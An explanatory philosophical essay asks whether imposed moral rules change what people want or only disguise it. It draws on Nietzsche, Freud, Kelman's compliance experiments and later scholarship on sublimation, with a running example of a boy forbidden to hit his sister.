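# Do imposed moral rules change what people want, or only disguise it?

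## What is the difference between suppressing, redirecting and replacing a desire?

Moral education passes on standards of right and wrong, chiefly from adults to children. Adults forbid some acts, explain why they are wrong, have children practise better ones and set an example. These methods work on conduct first, because that is what a parent or teacher can see. People have long disputed how far they also change what the child wants. One tradition, stated most sharply by the nineteenth-century German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, holds that a forbidden desire survives in a subtler form that the person's conscience fails to recognise. Another, found in Aristotle and the ancient Confucian philosopher Xunzi, holds that training from outside can change the desire itself.

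The dispute is hard to settle partly because the same improvement in behaviour can accompany quite different desires. Suppose that parents forbid their son to hit his younger sister, and he stops hitting her in front of them. They would see the same improvement in each of four cases. He may suppress the desire, holding back the desire or the thought of it while still having it, and hit her when nobody is watching. He may redirect the desire to a new object or outlet, for example by taking up a rough sport and knocking other boys over instead. The desire may be disguised, so that he seeks the old satisfaction in a form he does not recognise. For example, he may start reporting her faults to their parents "for her own good" without realising that he enjoys the scolding she gets. Or the desire may be replaced, so that he no longer wants to hurt her and wants other things, such as her company.

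People who obey more visibly can change less in private. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) describes an experiment from his doctoral research in which seventh-grade pupils were given a message about comic books that contradicted their views, and then wrote essays on the subject. The pupils he pressed hardest, with firm instructions and the promise of a reward, conformed most in their essays. But questionnaires before and after showed that attitudes changed most among pupils he had left freer to choose. An opinion about comic books is much slighter than a wish to hurt a sibling, but the result shows that more obedience does not always mean more private change.

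### Desires, drives and ends

The most widely held theory, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Desire* (2009), is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure at the thought of the thing, to its seeming good, or to the way it draws a person's attention. These theories can disagree in unusual cases. If a boy would never hit his sister now but still brightens when she falls over, he has lost the desire to hurt her according to the first theory, but not according to the pleasure theory. Usually these signs of desire occur together, and a desire has been fully replaced only when all of them are gone.

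A desire can also exist without being felt. The boy doing sums at school may have a standing desire to hit his sister, even though it plays no part in his mind at that moment. The desire becomes occurrent when it starts to affect what he thinks, feels or does. An afternoon of peaceful behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the desire has gone. A person may also repress a desire, in Freud's sense, by keeping it out of consciousness, where it continues to affect them.

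Philosophers separate wanting something for its own sake (an intrinsic desire) from wanting it as a means to something else (an instrumental one). The boy's desire for his sister to be unhurt is instrumental if he has it because he would otherwise lose his pocket money, and intrinsic if he has it because he cares about her. The two can coexist, and in most families they probably do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an intermediate kind a realizer desire. The boy has one if he wants to be gentle with his sister because gentleness is one way of being a good brother, which he wants to be for its own sake.

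A drive is broader than a desire. It is a lasting motivational tendency, such as aggression, that many different objects can satisfy. Katsafanas (2013), in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, argues that Nietzsche's drives are more than urges like hunger, because they shape how a person sees and evaluates the world. On his account, a drive is constant and has an aim distinct from its object. Sinhababu, in *Nietzsche's Humean (All-Too-Humean!) Theory of Motivation*, gives the example of a woman whose drive to eat has eating as its aim and a particular fig as its object. He proposes that a drive is simply a collection of desires that direct activity towards one aim. *Against Nietzsche's Theory of the Drives* (2015) finds that Nietzsche's own accounts of what a drive is are inconsistent with one another.

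On the sports field, the boy keeps his aim, knocking somebody down, but changes its object. This redirection is called sublimation if the new activity is more refined or more socially valued than the old, though Nietzsche and Freud use the word differently. When he informs on his sister, he keeps both the aim of hurting and the object, and changes only his method and how he explains it to himself. If the desire is replaced, he no longer wants to hurt her, though the drive may well remain and he may be combative all his life. A defender of Nietzsche's view can fairly ask where the aggression went, but the answer would not change the fact that the boy has stopped wanting his sister hurt.

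### Four tests

Some changes in the boy's situation should affect the four outcomes differently. The last row covers what he now does, or would like to do, about his sister.

| Test | Suppression | Redirection | Disguise | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Removal.** Does the hitting return when the rule and its sanction go? | Yes | Likely, if he loses the sport too | Likely, unless guilt still holds him back | No |
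| **Satisfaction.** Does satisfying the new desire weaken the old one? | No new desire for the old satisfaction | Yes, for a time | Yes, for a time | No old desire left to weaken |
| **Transfer.** Does the restraint hold in situations the rule never named? | No | Only while the outlet suffices | No, he hurts her in permitted ways | Yes |
| **Admission.** Can he admit the motive and still want to act? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

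No single row is enough to identify the outcome. What the boy admits distinguishes disguise from the other outcomes, while replacement requires both that he doesn't go back to hitting and that his restraint extends to other situations. A child can also show more than one outcome at once. The boy may have come to like his sister's company and still want to hit her on a bad day.

The published experiment closest to the removal test is one that Kelman reported in 1958. Black college freshmen in the United States heard one of four taped interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as having power over things the students needed, another as attractive, another as credible, and the last as none of these. The students then answered one questionnaire under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker merely prominent in their minds, and one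 with neither. The powerful speaker's influence showed only under surveillance. The attractive speaker's influence depended on the students having him in mind, while the credible speaker's influence did not depend on surveillance or on their having him in mind.

Kelman calls these three processes compliance, identification and internalisation. In its general sense, internalisation means coming to follow a rule as one's own after first following it because of other people. Kelman defines it more narrowly, as adopting a view because it fits values one already has. This limits what passing the removal test can show. Even with no one enforcing the rule, the boy might go on sparing his sister because his parents persuaded him that doing so serves something he already wanted.

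He might also pass for reasons unrelated to the rule. *Zooming in on Early Aggression* summarises research finding that physical aggression peaks between the ages of two and three and then falls for most children. *Co-occurring Trajectories of Direct Aggression and Prosocial Behaviors in Childhood* connects the decline of physical and verbal aggression with better self-regulation, verbal skills and conflict resolution. Parents who forbid hitting at three and drop the rule at eight will probably see little hitting, but it would have declined without the rule. A proper test needs a comparison with similar children who never had the rule. The boy might also pass because of introjection, a partial form of internalisation in which a person obeys to avoid guilt or shame without endorsing the rule. His parents cannot remove those feelings by announcing that the rule no longer applies.

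The satisfaction test is the weakest of the four. It assumes that desires fade once people get what they want, as a wish for aspirin fades when the headache does. Katsafanas treats this as the typical case, but Sinhababu calls the view popular but false. He argues that hunger, thirst and lust subside for a while because the body has evolved systems to regulate them, but that most intrinsic desires persist. Winning does not end an athlete's desire to win, and a nice birthday party does not end a parent's desire for a child's happiness. A hard match should leave the boy less inclined to hit his sister if aggression works like hunger, but it may not if aggression works like the wish to win, even if tackling and hitting express the same drive. And if he doesn't hit her after a match, the reason may be that he is exhausted.

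Transfer to other situations is more informative. In a 1960 experiment, Kelman promoted a new science education programme to two audiences. He linked it to admired or disliked social groups for one audience and to the value of personal responsibility for the other. The second audience's attitudes were more flexible and carried over more readily to other issues. For the boy, the relevant situations are those in which he could hurt his sister without hitting her. Developmental psychologists call such behaviour indirect or relational aggression (exclusion, rumours, the silent treatment). Ingram (2013), in *From hitting to tattling to gossip*, proposes that socialisation gradually turns impulses towards physical aggression into impulses towards indirect aggression. He points out that physical aggression falls during the years when indirect aggression rises, that the same individuals engage in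 both, and that dominant individuals use indirect aggression more often. *Interplay of normative beliefs and behavior in developmental patterns*, which followed adolescents from age 13 to 16, likewise suggests that relational aggression may increase as physical aggression declines.

These patterns are consistent with children redirecting or disguising an impulse that a rule has blocked, but also with children learning to talk and manage friendships at about the age when they grow out of hitting. Ingram's paper is a theoretical review, and a correlation between two age trends cannot show whether the prohibition caused the switch. Indirect aggression also need not involve self-deception. *Adolescent Social Networks and Physical, Verbal, and Indirect Aggression in China* describes it as an attempt to inflict hurt while seeming not to intend it, so the disguise is meant for other people. A boy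 who excludes his sister from a game and knows exactly why has suppressed one way of acting on his desire and found another that the rule doesn't forbid.

Only the admission test works for the self-deceived boy, whose reports about his sister may be sincere. Ingram and Bering (2010), in *Children's tattling*, studied 40 children in two preschools, who were about four years old on average at the start, and found that their reports of one another's misdeeds were usually truthful. *Tattling as Punishment*, a conference paper, treats such reports as a way for young children to enforce moral norms. But we can't infer the boy's motive from the truth of his reports, because a true report can hurt as much as a false one. We would need to know whether he would still want to report his sister once he saw that he enjoyed watching her get into trouble. Seeing this gives him no reason to stop if his real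 motive was concern for her, but if the concern was a cover, he should lose interest or look for another cover.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Richard Brandt's view that the desires that make a person better off when satisfied are those that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In *Value, affect, drive*, Katsafanas reconstructs Nietzsche's view that a person values something when a drive inclines him towards it and he does not disapprove of that inclination. A disguised desire can meet the second condition because the person misjudges what inclines him.

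The test relies on self-knowledge, which is itself in doubt. Nietzsche thought that people can scarcely name even their cruder drives, and that is plausible of a six-year-old even if we don't accept the rest of his psychology. A brazen boy may admit that he likes seeing her punished and carry on anyway, while a suggestible one may confess to malice he never felt.

### Three ways of imposing a rule

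Parents can impose the same rule in quite different ways. They can use sanction, punishing their son for hitting his sister or rewarding him for restraint. They can use instruction with reasons, explaining that hitting hurts her and that she has begun to be afraid of him. Or they can use guided practice, having him act every day as a kind brother would, letting her go first and helping her up when she falls, whether or not he feels like it. This practice is meant to produce habituation, in which a person acquires a desire or pleasure by repeatedly acting like someone who already has it. Habituation is central to the moral psychology of Aristotle and Xunzi.

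Sanction most directly gives the boy an instrumental desire to avoid the punishment. On Sinhababu's account, instrumental desires vanish when a person stops believing that the means will serve the end, which would explain why restraint that rests on punishment alone should fail the removal test. For the other two methods, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes mechanisms that might create an intrinsic desire. Michael Smith suggests that believing one would want something if one were rational tends to produce a desire for it. But the new desire may only be a way of satisfying an older desire to be rational or moral, and a person cannot easily tell the two apart by introspection. Timothy Schroeder proposes that reward-based learning can create an intrinsic desire without reasoning. An infant wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence regularly comes before both,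 so the infant comes to want her presence for its own sake. Practice might work on the boy in a similar way if he regularly found it pleasant to be kind to his sister.

Kelman's experiments cover power and credibility, which correspond roughly to sanction and to instruction from someone the listener trusts. They do not cover guided practice, because in each experiment people received a single persuasive message and Kelman then measured the opinions they expressed. Applying evidence about one method to another requires further argument. The methods also overlap at home, because a parent who explains the reasons for a rule can usually also take away a child's pocket money.

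### Why "only" matters

It would be easy to collect cases of people whose strict upbringing left them spiteful in respectable ways, and of people who came to love what their parents once made them do. Both collections could be accurate, because rules could disguise desires in some cases and reshape them in others, even in the same family and with the same rule.

The disguise claim is that imposed moral rules never change what people want and only produce subtler, disguised desires. The reshaping claim is that rules imposed from outside can, under some conditions, change what a person wants for its own sake. One well-established case of replacement would therefore refute the disguise claim. Even many cases of disguise would not refute the reshaping claim, though they would suggest that those conditions are rare.

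A defender of the disguise claim can always reply that an apparent replacement is a disguise nobody has seen through yet. Sometimes that will be true. But the reply needs evidence if the boy leaves his sister alone for years after the rule has lapsed, is kind to her in ways nobody asked for, and can examine his motives honestly and still care about her welfare. Otherwise no behaviour could count against the claim, and parents could learn nothing from it about what their rules do. Defenders of the reshaping claim can similarly blame every failure on bad training, so they need to say beforehand which conditions are supposed to work.

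The disguise claim can also be made true by definition. Psychological hedonists hold that people have only one intrinsic desire, an innate desire for pleasure. On that view, no rule can change what anyone ultimately wants, but neither can friendship, parenthood or falling in love, so moral rules have no special power to disguise desires.

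## How is a forbidden desire supposed to become a subtler one?

Anyone defending the disguise claim has to explain how a desire can survive a rule against it, change form and escape the notice of the person who has it. Nietzsche gives his fullest explanation in *“Guilt,” “Bad Conscience,” and the Like*, the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887; available from Standard Ebooks in an early English translation). The essay is a speculative history of guilt, and much of it concerns cruelty. Nietzsche argues that in early societies a creditor who could not get his money back could hurt the debtor instead, and that creditors accepted this as payment because people enjoyed inflicting pain. He says people were open about this enjoyment: royal weddings included executions, noble households kept someone to taunt, and the first readers of *Don Quixote* laughed at scenes that leave modern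 readers with a bitter taste.

Modern Europeans are ashamed of taking pleasure in cruelty, but in section 7 Nietzsche suggests that the craving for it may have survived. It would only have needed "a certain sublimation and subtilisation", moving from the body to the imagination and taking a name so respectable that even someone with a fastidious conscience would not suspect it. One of his examples is "tragic pity". A man who weeps in the theatre while a hero suffers thinks he feels compassion, but if Nietzsche is right, part of his pleasure comes from watching the suffering. Nietzsche says only that the craving has "perhaps" survived, and he calls his preceding remarks on the pleasure of cruelty conjecture.

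He also claims that cruelty had to become subtler because pain hurts more than it once did, and he supports this with the racist falsehood that Black people feel less pain than Europeans. The claim is unnecessary to his argument, since shame would be enough to make people give up open cruelty.

### Instincts that turn inward

In section 16 Nietzsche imagines roaming, warlike peoples whom conquerors forced to live in a state under threat of punishment. He compares them to sea animals that had to become land animals or die. Their old instincts "had not immediately ceased their demands", but these people could seldom satisfy them, and then only by secret and indirect means. Nietzsche argues that an instinct with no outlet in the world turns inward, so people who could no longer attack their enemies began to attack themselves, and that this was the origin of the bad conscience. He calls this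 process internalisation, meaning a change in the direction of an instinct, not the adoption of a rule as one's own.

Section 18 extends the idea to altruism. People who deny themselves for the sake of others take pleasure in doing so, and Nietzsche calls this pleasure "a phase of cruelty", with the self as victim. Suppose the boy who may not hit his sister begins to reproach himself harshly for wanting to. In Nietzsche's view, he has only turned his aggression on himself, though his parents would probably take this for moral progress. His conscience would be an outlet for his aggression as well as an obstacle to it.

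In the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche argues that punishment alone does not make a forbidden desire subtler. He thinks remorse is rare in prisons. The convict sees the authorities spy, deceive, rob and kill with a good conscience, so he concludes that something went wrong with his plan, not that such acts are wrong in themselves. Punishment makes people more fearful, more cunning and better able to control their desires, which tames them without making them better. It contributes to the bad conscience only indirectly, by keeping people from acting on forbidden desires.

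This is suppression, which doesn't require the boy to disguise his desire to hurt his sister. He needs to disguise it only if he has also come to disapprove of hurting her. Disguised desires should therefore be more common among children who have adopted their parents' disapproval than among children who only fear being caught.

### Love, art and moral disapproval

A year earlier, in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche had made a similar suggestion about sex. In section 189, he compares the English Sunday to a fast, because it is so holy and tedious that people long to get back to work. He argues that a period of moral severity can also act as a fast for a drive, which has to submit and go hungry but becomes purer and sharper. He offers this as a hint about why, under the pressure of Christian judgments, the sexual drive sublimated itself into passionate love.

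The history is doubtful, because Sappho and Catullus wrote passionate love poetry before Christianity. The example also differs from tragic pity, since a man in love usually knows that he desires the woman he loves. If restraint turned lust into love, it redirected or enriched the desire without having to hide it.

Nietzsche makes a bolder claim in section 229 of *Beyond Good and Evil* than in the *Genealogy*. He argues that almost everything people call higher culture rests on cruelty in a more spiritual and more intense form, and that the "wild beast" in human beings never died. His examples include the Roman at the arena, the Christian in raptures over the cross, the Spaniard at a burning or a bullfight, and the admirer of Wagner who surrenders herself to *Tristan and Isolde*. He also includes people who enjoy their own suffering, such as ascetics and penitents. Even seekers of knowledge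 are cruel, he argues, because they force themselves to accept what they would rather deny.

By this point the word "cruelty" covers too much. A Roman who watches a man die wants the man to suffer, or at least enjoys it, but a scholar who accepts an unwelcome result may want the truth more than he minds the discomfort. People put up with pain at the dentist without wanting it, so we can't infer that the scholar wants pain from the fact that he puts up with it.

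In section 219 Nietzsche calls moral condemnation the favourite revenge of shallow people on those who are less so, and remarks that "malice spiritualises". The boy who reports his sister's faults "for her own good" would be a small example. In section 194 Nietzsche argues that charitable people often want to possess those they help, and that they reveal this by becoming jealous when someone else helps first. Someone who only wanted the needy to be better off should be pleased. He accuses parents of the same desire to possess, saying that they turn their child into something like themselves and call this an upbringing.

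The helper's jealousy is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on what he says about himself. It isn't conclusive, since he may also enjoy feeling useful or doubt that his rival will do the job properly. But it shows that one could look for a disguised desire by finding a situation where the desire and its cover would lead to different reactions.

### The argument in steps

Nietzsche does not set these ideas out as a formal argument, but we can reconstruct one from them:

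1. A drive keeps its pressure when something blocks its usual outlet.
2. The drive can find satisfaction in other objects and activities.
3. A person's conscience blocks the outlets that he recognises as forbidden.
4. The drive therefore goes on finding satisfaction in outlets that he fails to recognise.

The last step requires only selection, not an agent inside the person who knows about the desire and invents a disguise for it. A gardener who pulls up every weed she recognises will be left with weeds that look like her seedlings. In the same way, the boy may stumble on many ways of upsetting his sister. He feels guilty about the ones he recognises as unkind and gives them up. He keeps the others because they satisfy him and nothing makes him stop.

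He need not be unusually bad at recognizing his own spite for this to happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that he starts with a hundred crude ways of hurting her and a hundred subtle ones, and that each month guilt ends nine in ten of the crude ones but only one in ten of the subtle ones. After one month, ten crude ways and ninety subtle ones remain; after two, one crude way and eighty-one subtle ones. This requires only that he occasionally finds new outlets and tends to repeat whatever satisfies him, even if he doesn't know why it does. If he later learns to see informing as spite, guilt will end that too, and what remains will be even harder to spot. So a more exacting conscience could produce subtler desires without anyone intending it.

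Nietzsche thinks people sometimes prefer not to know. In section 230 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, he describes a tendency of the mind to shut out what it could learn, and even to let itself be deceived. This tendency would speed up the change from a forbidden desire to a subtler one, but the argument works without it.

However, the fourth step doesn't quite follow, because conscience also allows outlets that a person recognises as such and thinks harmless. When the boy takes up rugby, he and his parents may know exactly why he enjoys it. To conclude that the remaining outlets must be disguised, we have to add that his conscience condemns the drive in every form.

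Some moralities leave a desire almost no honest outlet. A rule against hitting leaves many honest outlets for aggression, but a rule against ever wanting to hurt anyone leaves few or none. If the argument is sound, disguise should be most common among people taught that the wish itself is wicked, and redirection should be more common among children whose parents forbid only the act. Nietzsche's favourite examples come from Christianity, which he accuses of attacking the passions themselves.

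The argument depends most on its first premise, that a drive keeps its pressure when a rule blocks its outlet. Hardly anyone would deny that some drives can take more than one object, or that guilt makes people give up things they recognise as wrong. But if a blocked drive loses its pressure, it won't lead the boy to a substitute, and his good behaviour may be just what it seems. A harmless new desire would get past his conscience as easily as a well-disguised old one, so we can't tell which he has from the fact that his remaining desires all look innocent.

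Nietzsche gives little evidence for this premise. In the *Genealogy* he relies on an imagined prehistory and writes only that the instincts did not cease their demands "immediately". They may still have ceased them later, so his argument needs a stronger claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Nietzsche's philosophical psychology describes some of his biological explanations as purely speculative "just so stories", and the story of the half-animals deserves the same caution. In section 231 of *Beyond Good and Evil* he does claim that, although learning changes us, there is something unteachable at the bottom of each person, but he doesn't claim that this includes everything a person wants.

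### What long discipline can produce

Nietzsche also credits imposed rules with producing a motive that earlier people lacked, and he describes it with open admiration. Early in the second essay of the *Genealogy*, he describes how custom, enforced for thousands of years by horrible punishments, made people regular and predictable. The process eventually produced what he calls the sovereign individual, someone who can make a promise and keep it whatever happens. This person's sense of responsibility has become "a dominating instinct", and he calls it his conscience.

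In section 188 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche calls every morality a tyranny against nature, but says this is no objection to it. Poets gained strength and freedom by submitting to metre and rhyme, and every artist knows that he obeys a thousand strict laws when he feels most inspired. Nietzsche argues that long obedience in one direction has always led in the end to something that makes life worth living, such as virtue, art, music, dance or reason. He admits that it also crushed a great deal of strength and talent.

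A defender of the disguise claim could reply that these achievements are old drives in a finer form, and Nietzsche would often agree. But the poet now cares about getting a line right, which he didn't before he learned the rules. Whether this is a new desire or a refined version of an old one depends on how we decide when two desires are the same. Nietzsche is also writing about peoples over centuries, and he points out that the command to obey is not addressed to individuals. The effects of generations of discipline on European thought may therefore be a poor guide to what five years of it will do for one child.

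He is more practical in *Daybreak* (1881). Section 109 lists six ways of reducing the force of a drive:

1. Avoid opportunities to satisfy it, for longer and longer periods, until it withers.
2. Satisfy it only at fixed times, which leaves quiet intervals and may make it possible to move on to the first method.
3. Indulge it without restraint until it becomes disgusting. The danger is that of the rider who gallops his horse to death and breaks his own neck.
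4. Connect it with a painful thought, such as hell or the contempt of people one respects, until the idea of satisfying it becomes painful too.
5. Divert energy from it through hard work, a new pleasure or the satisfaction of some other drive.
6. Weaken the whole body and mind, as ascetics do, so that the drive weakens with everything else.

Parents use several of these methods. They keep the children apart, allow roughhousing only before supper, tell their son how disappointed his grandmother would be, or send him out to dig the garden. Only the fifth method clearly redirects the drive. The fourth attaches a second feeling to the desire and may leave the boy both wanting to hit his sister and dreading it, much as in introjection. The first and third are supposed to reduce the desire itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a drive keeps its pressure whatever we do.

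Nietzsche adds that we don't choose to fight a drive. When the boy struggles against his temper, a rival drive opposes it, such as fear of disgrace or a wish for peace or love, and his intellect is only that drive's tool. A rule can therefore affect him only by drawing on something he already wants. But it can still change his desires. If his love for his sister grows until he no longer wants to hurt her, what he wants has changed, even though the love was there from the start.

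### Kaufmann, Gemes and Lichtenstein on sublimation

Scholars disagree about what Nietzsche means by sublimation and whether he recommends it. Walter Kaufmann, whose book shaped how English-speaking readers understood Nietzsche after the Second World War, took sublimation to be Nietzsche's ideal of self-mastery. On this reading, our impulses are in chaos, and we can either repress many of them, which cripples us, or use reason to organise them. Kaufmann's example is a barbarian who wants to torture his enemy and learns to want to beat a rival at the Olympic games instead.

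Kaufmann relied partly on a notebook entry in which Nietzsche proposes to put the affects, his word for emotions and passions, into service rather than weaken or destroy them. Nietzsche writes that this may take a long tyranny, but that in the end we can set the affects free again and they will willingly go where our interests lie. Such affects would pass the removal test, because they need the constraint only during training.

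Gemes (2009), in *Freud and Nietzsche on sublimation*, keeps the idea of organisation but drops the emphasis on reason. He argues that Freud never managed to distinguish sublimation from neurotic symptoms, and that Nietzsche offers a way to do so. Sublimation integrates the self, while repression and symptoms split it. In sublimation, a weaker drive shifts from its primary aim to a secondary one that fits the person's master drive, which organises the others. In a symptom, the weaker drive is split off and expressed in a way that conflicts with the rest of the person's life.

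Suppose the boy's strongest wish is to become a great rugby player. If his aggression goes into his tackling, it serves that wish, and Gemes would call it sublimated. If he is gentle for weeks and then breaks his sister's favourite toy without knowing why, his aggression has split off. The criterion is attractive because we only have to ask whether an activity supports or disrupts what the person mainly wants, not whether it is socially respectable.

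Integration in Gemes's sense does not settle whether a desire is disguised, though. Imagine a judge whose master drive is for justice and whose pleasure in severe sentences makes him work harder at it. His cruelty is well integrated, but he may not know that he is cruel. A man who knows that he has a vicious temper and loses it every few months has self-knowledge but a divided character. A person can therefore have either integration or self-knowledge without the other, and parents who succeed in giving their son a unified character may still have taught him to deceive himself.

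Lichtenstein, in *Nietzsche contra Sublimation*, argues that Kaufmann and Gemes read too much approval into Nietzsche's word "sublimation". German writers of his time used it mainly in chemistry, where a solid that sublimates turns directly into vapour and may settle again as a purer solid. Lichtenstein thinks Nietzsche usually extends this image to the mind, so that a vaporised drive may become purer and stronger, rise, or become thin and otherworldly. Nietzsche praises the first two outcomes more often than the third.

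Several passages support Lichtenstein. In *Human, All Too Human*, Nietzsche writes that modern people know vanity only in its feeblest forms, in "sublimations and small doses". Elsewhere he mocks the scholar whose indifference to religion has sublimated itself into a careful avoidance of religious people. Neither example sounds like self-mastery. Lichtenstein also argues that Gemes's account does not fit the section on love, because Nietzsche is discussing powerful drives that need to go hungry there and does not mention a weaker drive that comes to serve a stronger one. He grants that the two accounts are compatible to the extent that they stress different passages.

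The chemical metaphor helps to explain why Nietzsche finds the disguise claim so natural, since iodine vapour is still iodine. When he writes in *Human, All Too Human* that unselfish action is a sublimation in which the basic element seems almost to have dispersed, he assumes that a careful observer could still find it. The metaphor presupposes that the underlying desire stays the same, which someone like Aristotle would dispute.

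Lichtenstein's reading also weakens the first premise. If vanity survives only in small doses, something has reduced it as well as refined it, and a vain person today wants admiration less than his ancestors did. Similarly, the boy may still take a faint pleasure in his sister's misfortunes but no longer want that pleasure enough to seek it. His sister would have good reason to think that his desire had changed, even if a defender of the disguise claim could say that it was still present.

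### Can a drive wither away?

In *Nietzsche on the necessity of repression* (2018), Pearson argues that Nietzsche also recommends getting rid of some drives altogether. In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche praises people who give style to their character by adding a good deal of second nature and removing a piece of their first nature. In *Twilight of the Idols*, he writes that a rational education would have paralysed at least one of the modern person's conflicting systems of instinct so that another could grow strong. In *The Antichrist*, he wants to take a knife to Christian pity. Pearson explains this with Nietzsche's comparison of the self to a living body, which has to absorb what it can use and excrete what it can't.

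The best-known evidence on the other side is Nietzsche's attack on the Church for "castrating" the passions. Pearson reads it as a criticism of people who turn to eradication instinctively, who know no other method, or who use it on impulses that life depends on, such as sexual desire. On this reading, Nietzsche's attack doesn't rule out eliminating an impulse after reflection, if the impulse is useless or harmful.

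Most of these texts are weaker evidence against the first premise than they seem, because recommending that people destroy an impulse does not show that they can. Pearson acknowledges this difficulty. Nietzsche holds that impulses denied an outlet tend to return in harmful ways, but he never explains how cutting one out would avoid this or how we could tell that it had worked. In one notebook entry, he denies that anything in the mind is ever destroyed and says that ideas we overcome are only driven back or subordinated, though he is discussing ideas there, not drives.

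The passage in *Daybreak* is a more serious problem, since Nietzsche describes a method there, which is to leave a drive unsatisfied until it withers. Pearson also quotes a notebook entry according to which the useless part of an inherited drive disappears over time. In the section on the English Sunday, however, going without makes a drive hungrier and sharper. Both can be true if a drive sharpens during a short fast and withers during a long one. But then the first premise holds only for a time, and the outcome depends on how long a rule lasts and how completely it closes the drive's outlets. A boy who may not hit his sister on Sundays might look forward to Monday, while one who has had no chance to hit anybody for ten years might have lost the desire to.

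Pearson suggests saving the premise by restricting it, so that only drives indispensable to life return when we block them. A person could then lose a taste for a meat-free diet, one of his examples, without losing the drive for food. This distinction is sensible, but accepting it means accepting most of what the reshaping claim needs. Even if the boy's aggression is permanent, one offshoot of it, his wish to hurt his sister, could still disappear under this version of the premise. The distinction also becomes circular if we call an impulse indispensable only because it came back.

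Nietzsche's view of pity is further evidence against attributing the full disguise claim to him. Pearson reports that in the third essay of the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche describes how the weak infect the strong with pity, guilt and resentment. He considers this a disaster and wants healthy people to rid themselves of pity. But if pity were only disguised cruelty, getting rid of it would leave the cruelty in place, to be disguised as something else. His alarm makes more sense if moral teaching gave the strong an impulse they hadn't had before.

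## What did Freud add, and does the evidence support him?

Nietzsche mostly assumed that a blocked drive keeps its pressure. Sigmund Freud, the Viennese neurologist who founded psychoanalysis, gave a reason to think so. In *Instincts and Their Vicissitudes* (1915), he argues that people can move away from an external stimulus, such as a bright light, but cannot escape one that arises inside their own bodies. As Popa and Reynolds explain in *Beyond the Death-Drive*, a drive in this sense presses constantly, and a person has to change something in the world to satisfy it.

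Hunger fits this description, since it returns every few hours whatever happens outside the body, but aggression fits it less well. The boy usually wants to hit his sister because she has taken something of his or laughed at him, and he can often escape the provocation by leaving the room. Freud would have to show that the wish builds up even when nobody provokes the boy.

Freud also allows drives to change a good deal. *Techniques of Self-Knowledge in Nietzsche and Freud* points out that, for him, only a drive's ultimate aim, to remove the stimulation at its source, is fixed. The nearer aims that serve it can change any number of times. So for Freud, as for Nietzsche, the drive could last while the boy's wish to hurt his sister disappeared.

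Freud lists four things that can happen to a drive: reversal into its opposite, turning against the self, repression and sublimation. Reversal changes the aim, so a wish to hurt becomes a wish to be hurt. Turning against the self keeps the aim and changes the object. He discusses only these two in the essay, and he never published a full account of sublimation.

### Repression and the return of the repressed

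In *Repression*, from the same year, Freud says that a drive appears in the mind both as an idea and as a quantity of feeling, and that repression can affect the two differently. The boy might no longer be aware of wanting to hurt his sister but still feel uneasy whenever he is left alone with her. Bibliomania's *Repression*, a study guide to the paper, distinguishes two stages. The mind first keeps the idea out of consciousness, and later represses thoughts that have become connected with it.

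Freud thinks a repressed idea persists in the unconscious and produces offshoots, which can become conscious if they are distorted enough or if enough links separate them from the original idea. He also thinks a repressed drive grows more freely because conscious thought no longer checks it, whereas Nietzsche suggested in *Daybreak* that a drive without satisfaction could wither.

Freud calls the reappearance of such material the return of the repressed. No Subject's *Return of the Repressed*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of psychoanalysis, lists symptoms, fantasies, slips of the tongue and even some character traits among its forms. People usually fail to recognise what has returned. In one of Freud's examples, a patient's childhood fear of his father had become a fear of wolves. Similarly, the boy might start to fear that burglars will hurt his sister. An analyst could interpret this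 fear as the boy's own disguised wish to hurt her, but the boy may simply have heard about a burglary.

### Reaction formation and sublimation

In reaction formation, a person covers a desire with its opposite. Freudfile's *Psychoanalysis > Theory* quotes Freud's 1926 explanation that the mind protects a repression by strengthening the opposite attitude. His examples are pity, conscientiousness and cleanliness. The boy might become anxiously tender towards his sister, unable to bear it when she scrapes a knee.

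Reaction formation differs from the disguised desires Nietzsche describes. The spectator who pities a tragic hero gets some of the old satisfaction from the hero's suffering through that pity. A boy who fusses over his sister's knee may get none, because his tenderness works against his wish to hurt her. Unless the fussing also torments her, reaction formation is closer to suppression than to disguise, although the boy doesn't know he is suppressing anything.

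Sublimation does provide satisfaction. In *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), Freud cites an artist's joy in creating and a scientist's in solving problems. He thinks such pleasures are finer but milder than those of crude impulses, and that few people have the gifts to rely on them. On this account, sublimation can protect some people from frustration, but moral education cannot work this way for most children.

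Gemes finds Freud confused about how sublimation relates to repression and how it differs from a symptom. Symptoms and sublimations are both substitutes for a satisfaction the person has given up. If a woman scrubs her kitchen for five hours a day, Freud could call this a symptom of a repressed wish, but if she restores paintings for five hours a day, he could call it sublimation. We can't explain how the two activities differ in her mind by saying that society values one more than the other, and that answer would change if she moved to a society that placed more value on clean kitchens.

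Freud also changed how he used his terms. In *Three Essays on the Theory of Sexuality* (1905), he classed reaction formation as a kind of sublimation, but in 1915 he added a footnote saying that the two were generally distinct. Without a criterion such as Gemes's test of integration, an analyst can describe almost any respectable activity as a forbidden wish in another form, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against that description.

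### Why obedience does not bring peace

In *Civilization and Its Discontents*, Freud argues that society makes aggression harmless by turning it back against the person it came from. A part of the mind he calls the superego takes over the aggression and directs it at the ego, which would have liked to direct it at other people. He compares the superego to a garrison in a conquered city. Nietzsche had already suggested that blocked instincts turn inward, but Freud explains how this might happen in a child and why it would get worse.

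Freud thinks a small child has no natural sense that hurting his sister is bad, since it may give him pleasure. He obeys because he depends on his parents and dreads losing their love, which would leave him unprotected and open to punishment. He fears only being found out, so once he has held back, he has satisfied his parents and has no reason to feel guilty. Freud thinks many adults never get past this stage and will do whatever they like if they are sure nobody will find out.

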